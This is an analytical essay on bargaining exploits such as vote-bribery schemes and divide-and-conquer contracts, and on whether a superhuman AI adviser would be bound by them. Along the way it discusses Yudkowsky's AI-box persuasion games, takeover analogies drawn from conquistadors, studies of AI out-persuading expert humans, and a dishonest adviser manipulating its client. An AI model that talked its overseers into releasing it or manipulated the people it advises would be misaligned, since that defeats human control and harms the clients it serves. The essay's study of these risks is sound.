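A strategist who faces several people at once can sometimes use their choices against each other. In *Bribing Voters* (2004), Ernesto Dal Bó gives an extreme case, in which a property developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own together. The neighbours vote on the offer, and it passes with two votes. The price is so low, and the planned housing so dense, that each neighbour would lose the equivalent of, say, $10,000 if the sale went through.

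The developer promises each neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive, meaning the sale would have failed without it. The table shows what one neighbour gets in each case.

| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | Gains $0.01 |
| One votes yes and one votes no | 0 | Gains $0.01 (the $10,000 loss is repaid) |
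| Both vote yes | Loses $10,000 | Loses $9,999.99 |

Each neighbour is one cent better off voting yes, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. The sale would have passed without any one of them, so no vote is decisive and nobody gets the $10,000. The developer pays three cents, and the neighbours lose $30,000. She would make this offer even if the project earned her only $1,000. If one neighbour had owned the land alone, she would have had to pay them at least $10,000, and the harmful project would have failed.

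The trick works for a committee of any size, as long as proposals don't need a unanimous vote. Dal Bó suggests that it may help explain why some interest groups get political favours worth far more than they spend. He cites American data where the benefits were around 10,000 times the spending. These data do not show that anybody paid for votes in this way, since a group may also get cheap favours from politicians who already agree with it.

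### What the scheme depends on

The neighbours must believe the developer would pay. If exactly two of them voted yes, she would owe a little over $20,000, and a developer who stood to gain only $1,000 would be tempted to break her word. Dal Bó assumes she would pay, and suggests that a company dealing with one committee after another might keep its promises to protect its reputation. The developer must also be able to see how each person voted. The third requirement, which the published version calls a key condition, is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes (Dal Bó, 2007).

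Talking to each other does not save the neighbours if they care only about money and the result. They can all promise to vote no, but each is still one cent better off breaking the promise. A binding contract, such as one that fined anyone who voted yes, would save them. Dal Bó sees political parties partly as a way for legislators to enforce such agreements. Neighbours who vote together regularly may also be able to enforce their promises without a contract.

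Even a little guilt would outweigh one cent and stop the cheapest version of the scheme, but the developer could offer more. If voting yes felt as bad to each neighbour as losing $1,000, she could still win by promising each of them slightly over $1,000, plus the $10,000 for a decisive vote. She would pay about $3,000 in total, a tenth of the damage.

Changing the rules of the vote has a larger effect. The table gives the least the developer has to spend to be sure of winning, ignoring cents.

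| Voting arrangement | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| She sees each vote and can pay more for decisive ones | 0 |
| One neighbour makes the decision | $10,000 |
| She can pay only for a person's own vote, or only for the overall result | $20,000 |
| The sale needs all three votes | $30,000 |

A secret ballot puts the developer in the third row, because she can no longer tell whose vote was decisive. But when the voters represent other people, secrecy also prevents those people from seeing who voted against their interests. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret votes in general elections and public votes in legislatures whose constituents are well informed and ready to punish a bad vote.

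A secret ballot may not prevent bribery if the briber can see how each precinct voted. *Pivotal Patronage* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2009) shows that if a party promises benefits to whichever precinct gives it the most support, voters have a reason to support the party even when its policies are against their interests.

Requiring unanimity makes each vote decisive, so the developer has to compensate everybody, but it also lets any member block a good proposal. A compromise is to let the neighbours hear the developer's offers and then vote secretly on whether to switch to unanimity. She could still win for about $10,000 if all three had to approve the switch, and for about $20,000 if two did. If any one neighbour could insist on it, she would have to pay the full $30,000.

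Simple bribes can also be cheaper than the third row suggests when the briber does not know how much each person minds. Suppose each neighbour's loss is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and only that neighbour knows it. The developer pays a fixed sum to anyone who votes yes. A neighbour accepts if the bribe exceeds their loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. *Buying voters* (2024) sets out this calculation.

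If each neighbour votes yes whenever the loss is below a fraction *v* of $10,000, the chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A neighbour exactly at the cutoff therefore expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) × $10,000 by voting yes. This is at most 8/27 of $10,000, or about $2,963. Offering each neighbour slightly more than that persuades all three, even if they coordinate on the voting pattern they like best, as *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* assumes. The developer spends about $8,900, while the neighbours' combined losses average $15,000. Offering money to all three is cheaper than buying only the two votes she needs, because each person's vote is then less likely to matter.

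An adviser could explain any of these schemes in a few minutes. The person using one would still need enough money to make the promises believable, a way to check the votes, and, in most real elections and legislatures, a willingness to commit a crime. The neighbours also need little advice to defend themselves, just someone to point out the trick before the vote and draft the contract.

### Making refusal more costly

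Bribing a committee is one example of a problem Segal studies in *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), where one party makes offers to several others, each of whom is affected by what the rest accept. If the offers are public and binding, that party's profit equals the total surplus minus the total the others would get by each refusing. The party making the offers can therefore gain by making refusal less attractive, even if this reduces the surplus.

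Exclusive contracts can work this way. Suppose a supplier earns 8 from each of three customers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. A cheaper rival would enter the market if at least two of them were free to buy from it, and each free customer would then save 10. The supplier asks each customer in turn to sign a contract never to buy from a rival.

If Alder has signed and Birch has refused, Cedar's signature will decide whether the rival enters. The supplier would pay Cedar 10 for it, because keeping the rival out lets it earn 24 instead of 8. Birch can foresee that refusing would not bring the rival in, so it signs for a penny. Alder also signs for a penny, because if it refused, the supplier could pay Birch and Cedar 10 each and still keep 4. The supplier keeps its 24, and the three customers together lose savings of 30.

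If the supplier's profit were only 6 per customer, it could not afford to pay both Birch and Cedar, so Alder's refusal would bring the rival in. The supplier would therefore pay Alder 10, sign Birch for a penny and keep about 8.

The order of approach matters here. Segal notes that when customers decide one after another, exclusion at no cost can be the only equilibrium. If they decide at the same time, there can be another equilibrium, which they all prefer, in which they all refuse. Talking to each other could help them reach it, although talk could not save the neighbours from the developer. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the best order in which to win people over for a large class of such problems. An adviser could do this calculation well.

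A party that could commit itself to any scheme could do even better. Segal shows that it would choose the deal with the largest total surplus and threaten anyone who refused with the worst outcome it could arrange. One of his applications is the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several competing nations. Suppose two nations would each gain 20 from owning the weapon and lose 50 if the other got it. The seller could keep the weapon and charge each nation almost 50 for not selling it to the other, as long as both believed the seller would carry out its threat.

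Sometimes the strategist needs each person to believe that their own choice will decide the outcome. Suppose a company's shares are worth 10 each and would be worth 15 under a new owner. A shareholder who thinks the takeover will succeed anyway will not sell for less than 15, which leaves the buyer no profit. The buyer could instead offer slightly more than 10, on condition that every shareholder accepts. Any refusal would end the takeover, so each shareholder does best to accept, and the buyer gets nearly the whole gain.

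This works only in small groups. If each shareholder has a 1% chance of losing the letter or forgetting to reply, everyone in a group of ten will accept about 90% of the time, but everyone in a group of a thousand will accept only about once in 23,000 attempts. If the buyer stops requiring everyone to accept, each shareholder will know that one reply hardly ever matters and will hold out for 15 again. Segal proves a general version of this result. A large group is therefore hard to exploit with an offer that needs everyone's consent, but its size doesn't protect it from the developer's bribes, which work because no single vote matters.

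Keeping offers private can also weaken a strategist. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that offers designed to divide a group can succeed when everyone sees them, but not in equilibrium when each person sees only their own offer and, after an unexpected one, still assumes that the others got the offers they were expecting. The developer's bribes are an exception, because voting yes pays one cent more whatever anyone else has heard.

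The customers' best defence is to bargain together. If Alder, Birch and Cedar formed a purchasing group that signed for all of them or none, the supplier would have to pay them 30 to protect a profit of 24, so it would not try. They would need to form the group before the supplier reached Alder, and trust each other not to leave it for a private payment.

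## Would a superhuman adviser be held to these limits?

The evidence so far comes from people and from AI models that negotiate at best somewhat better than people. An adviser far more skilled than either might not face the same limits. Writers on advanced AI disagree about how much extra intelligence helps in human affairs, and few of them discuss an AI that can only give advice.

### The case for large returns

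Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that an AI might develop, two of which bear directly on bargaining. *Strategising* is the ability to plan for distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition, and *social manipulation* is the ability to get people and organisations to do what the AI wants.

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that persuasion alone could get a confined AI released. He played the AI in text conversations with two people who had each said that no argument would make them release it, and both did. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Yudkowsky has kept the transcripts secret, and his opponents knew that no real AI would escape, so the games are weak evidence about what people would do if a mistake could be disastrous. They also involved an AI persuading its own keeper, whereas a negotiator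 has to persuade the other side.

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small advantage can be enough to conquer a much stronger opponent. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, who each took control of a large region within a few years in the early 1500s. Their weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo describes conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. He had read several histories since first making the argument and had not changed his mind.

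Critics reply that European diseases had devastated the Americas, although this does not explain Afonso's success. A more serious weakness of these examples as a guide to bargaining is that the conquistadors used force, so their victims could not protect themselves by refusing a deal. Pizarro, for example, kidnapped the Inca emperor. The alliances, however, fit bargaining theory well. Many of the peoples who joined Cortés were already enemies or subjects of the Aztecs, so their alternative to joining him was poor, and they and Cortés could both gain at the Aztecs' expense. An adviser might find many such openings for an army but would find few for someone buying a machine.

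### The case for small returns

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that superior information processing helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but at long range neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect a similar limit on plans that depend on many people over many years. They also doubt that greater intelligence makes people easy to manipulate, and point out that being much cleverer than a dog does not make it easy to talk the dog out of a bone.

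Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who went on to run large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. If information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%. But this compares only people, and an AI might exceed all of them by far more than they differ from one another. A single negotiation is also over within hours or weeks. By their own argument, AI should be very useful over such short periods, so their case counts against using AI for long-term strategy more than against using it to negotiate a better price for a machine.

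Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took an intermediate position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He asked what limits a project once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with enough pilots, for example, may still lack planes. His list includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, the laws of physics, and human laws and habits. He expected intelligence to provide ways around many of these obstacles in time. The other side's alternative to a deal is an obstacle of this kind, since argument cannot change it but an invention might.

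By 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that a government could use AI as a "virtual Bismarck" to plan its diplomacy and military strategy, and that countries without comparable AI would be "outsmarted at every turn". The two essays are compatible, because both describe millions of copies of an AI that can act as well as advise. A government with a virtual Bismarck may also have autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda.

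The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They argued that people have always become more powerful by using tools, so we should compare AI with people who use AI. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They repeated this position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), and added that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor reason for anyone else to adopt their view.

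Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. *AI is not normal technology*, a separate reply from 2026, argues that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are failing. It cites research showing that AI models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027 if the trend continued. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI forecasters put the probability of one event at 7% and 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster put it at 5% to 10%. Matching the best human forecasters would count against the prediction about forecasting, but it would not show how far anyone can surpass them. A negotiator also has to forecast the behaviour of someone who is trying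 to be hard to predict.

### Persuading people against their interests

The bargaining range limits only people who know their own interests. In the machine sale, persuasion can mislead the buyer about what the machine will earn. It could also make the buyer want the machine more for its own sake, which would actually raise the buyer's reservation value and leave no mistake to discover.

In 2025 the best evidence came from short debates. *AI is not normal technology* cites an experiment published that year in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent when it had personal information about the listener. But most of the human persuaders in such studies were ordinary members of the public.

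In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the humans a much better chance. Persuaders argued by text for a British policy, typically for about 14 minutes, and listeners rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares listeners with people who had chatted about something neutral.

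| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement | Additional shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

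This matters for an adviser because a client speaking across a table cannot deliver 300 words in an instant. The slowed-down AI was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, so a client who relayed its short messages might persuade about as well as a coached champion, if the words worked equally well coming from a person. By email, the client could send the longer version. Learning from the AI beforehand seems less useful. The debaters spent eight hours studying what it would have said in their own past conversations and improved by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

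Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would do little to help someone who had already signed a binding contract. A right to cancel within a few days or weeks might help, but the researchers did not measure how much of the effect remained by then.

Getting someone to act is different from changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In a negotiation, this kind of persuasion would help a seller more with a buyer who already wanted the deal than with one who disliked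 what was on offer.

The nearest test to a price concession was in the study with the debaters, where Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also let listeners give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerned people acting against their own interests. The experiment only partly tests it, because listeners may have valued the charity's work and £1 is not much to lose. The researchers also didn't test experienced negotiators. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), and a firm usually knows a good deal about its own business.

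With effects this large, the bargaining range does not reliably protect a careless or badly informed party, but the effects are far too small to suggest that an AI can talk anyone into anything. A much more capable AI might do better, and nobody has measured where the limit lies. The 60% limit on the prosecutor's persuasion applies only to a listener who reasons perfectly, so it does not show how far such an AI could persuade real people.

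### Refusing to listen

A reputation for extraordinary persuasion can drive customers away. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a probability *q* that talking to the seller will end with it paying 130 for a machine worth 100. Otherwise it expects to pay 80. Its average gain from talking is

20(1 − *q*) − 30*q*,

which is negative if *q* is above 40%. A buyer who fears worse odds than that should refuse to talk, and the seller then loses its own gain of 20. To win the buyer back, the seller could let it return the machine, or pay for an inspection by someone the buyer chooses. Either promise gives up some of the advantage that superhuman persuasion was supposed to bring.

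This defence requires the buyer to know what it is facing, and an adviser can work out of sight. Listeners in the debating study were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt deceived had almost no relationship to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A bad reputation would therefore have to come from people who checked the claims afterwards and told others. Buyers could also check claims before they sign, and an AI of their own could make that much easier.

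### Rival advisers and large firms

If the buyer has an equally good adviser, much of the seller's advantage should disappear, as it did for lawyers in New Jersey. The legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller rejects this possibility in *Game Over* (2024). He accepts that AI could reveal each side's alternatives and interests so clearly that people would quickly agree to split the surplus. But he expects large firms to use better tools, more data and specialist staff to take nearly all of it, whatever the other side does. They would also use AI to improve their own alternatives and worsen everyone else's, which would shift the bargaining range.

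Eidenmüller's main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot to renegotiate contracts with 89 suppliers. The chatbot offered each supplier a limited menu, such as a longer notice period before Walmart could end the contract in return for a discount or later payment. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers and saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. That is a modest gain for one of the world's largest buyers, although the chatbot was simple by current standards. Walmart could insist on a menu because suppliers needed its business, as they would have with a human buyer. Eidenmüller expects firms with little competition to benefit most. AI may therefore do more to increase the value of market power than to replace it.

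A weak AI may be a poor defence against a strong one. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier research in which people easily exploited AI negotiators by persisting or sending messages designed to mislead them. A firm that let such a model make binding deals could do worse than a firm with no AI. Amodei argues that the only adequate defence against powerful AI is comparably powerful AI, and worries that the leader in AI might keep extending its lead by using each generation to build the next. If he is right, rivals might be unable to get an equally capable adviser when they most need one.

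Equal access would bring a different problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if both sides of an argument rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that build those systems gain influence over the result. A company could decide which positions its models will argue for. In a negotiation, it could also make its adviser a little less helpful to one side, possibly without either client noticing.

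### Small advantages over many deals

An adviser that gets only a little more from each deal might still make its client very rich, much as Kokotajlo's conquerors grew stronger with each victory. Suppose each deal creates a surplus worth 4% of the client's current wealth. A client who gets half of every surplus grows 2% richer with each deal and has about 7.2 times its starting wealth after 100 deals. If the client gets 80% of every surplus, it has about 23 times its starting wealth.

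| Client's share of each surplus | Client's wealth after 100 deals (start = 1) | Partners' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 50.5 | 0 |

These figures assume that deals grow in proportion to the client's wealth. If the surplus from each deal stays at 4% of the client's *starting* wealth, 100 deals multiply that wealth by 3 at a half share and by 4.2 at an 80% share. The better bargainer then ends up with 1.4 times as much wealth, rather than 3.2 times.

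The client also needs partners who will repeatedly accept 20% of the surplus. A partner with no alternative gains by accepting. In the table, partners as a group do only about 10% worse than they would with even splits, because a richer client brings them larger deals. But most partners can go elsewhere. Suppose each could get an even split of another deal that creates 70% as much surplus. Partners would then refuse anything below 35% of the original surplus, so the client could get at most 65%, and its wealth would grow 13-fold instead of 23-fold. Some people also refuse lopsided offers out of resentment. If partners refused more than about 37% of the client's offers, demanding 80% would leave the client poorer than always splitting evenly.

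The number of deals matters more than the client's share. A client that makes 200 deals and splits every surplus evenly multiplies its wealth by 52, slightly more than one that makes 100 deals and takes the whole surplus each time. An adviser good at finding partners could therefore make its client extremely rich without driving a hard bargain. The partners would gain too, but outsiders might still have reason to fear what the client could do with the money.

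A collective refusal to deal is difficult to organise because a single partner that refuses loses its own gain and barely slows the client down. Each partner may therefore continue to deal even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Governments can sometimes solve this by making refusal compulsory. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to stop its companies from selling advanced chips to China, because he thinks the danger of helping an authoritarian government build powerful AI outweighs the profit from the sales.

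### Following advice to the letter

A person who does everything an adviser recommends has in effect delegated the decisions to it. Barak and Edelman distinguish an *AI advisor* from an *AI CEO*. An AI advisor recommends a decision and explains how it will improve something that people can measure, such as market share. An AI CEO pursues a long-term strategy that has no short explanation, so people have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which can be fully justified only by an enormous tree of possible moves. A client who obeys advice without understanding it is in effect relying on an AI CEO, even though the AI never acts itself.

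The client may do best to follow a superhuman adviser's instructions. Teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but *AI is not normal technology* says that advantage ended around 2013. After that, the person had nothing useful to add, and the same could become true of the client.

The restriction to advice still limits how much the client can do. A chatbot can negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once, while one person can relay messages in only a few conversations. Since the number of deals has such a large effect on the client's wealth, the client may lose more by making fewer deals than by negotiating each one less skilfully. The client could hire employees to relay the advice, but they might leak it, disobey it or demand a share of the profits. Amodei makes a related point about dictators, who need people to carry out their orders, and those people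 sometimes refuse. An adviser does not remove the protection that such refusals provide, though fully autonomous weapons would weaken it.

A client can also keep a real veto by insisting on reasons. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. If an adviser recommends holding out for 90 because a rival will match that price, the client can ask the rival for a written offer. Advice to sell a profitable subsidiary at a loss, for reasons that will become clear in three years, is harder to check, like the queen sacrifice. A client who rejects all such advice gives up some good plans, but if Barak and Edelman are right about long-range strategy, those plans are worth less than they seem.

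The restriction offers little protection if the adviser is dishonest, because the client is the person it has the most opportunity to persuade. Amodei worries that an AI that knew someone for years could reshape all of their opinions. Yudkowsky's games were about the same danger.
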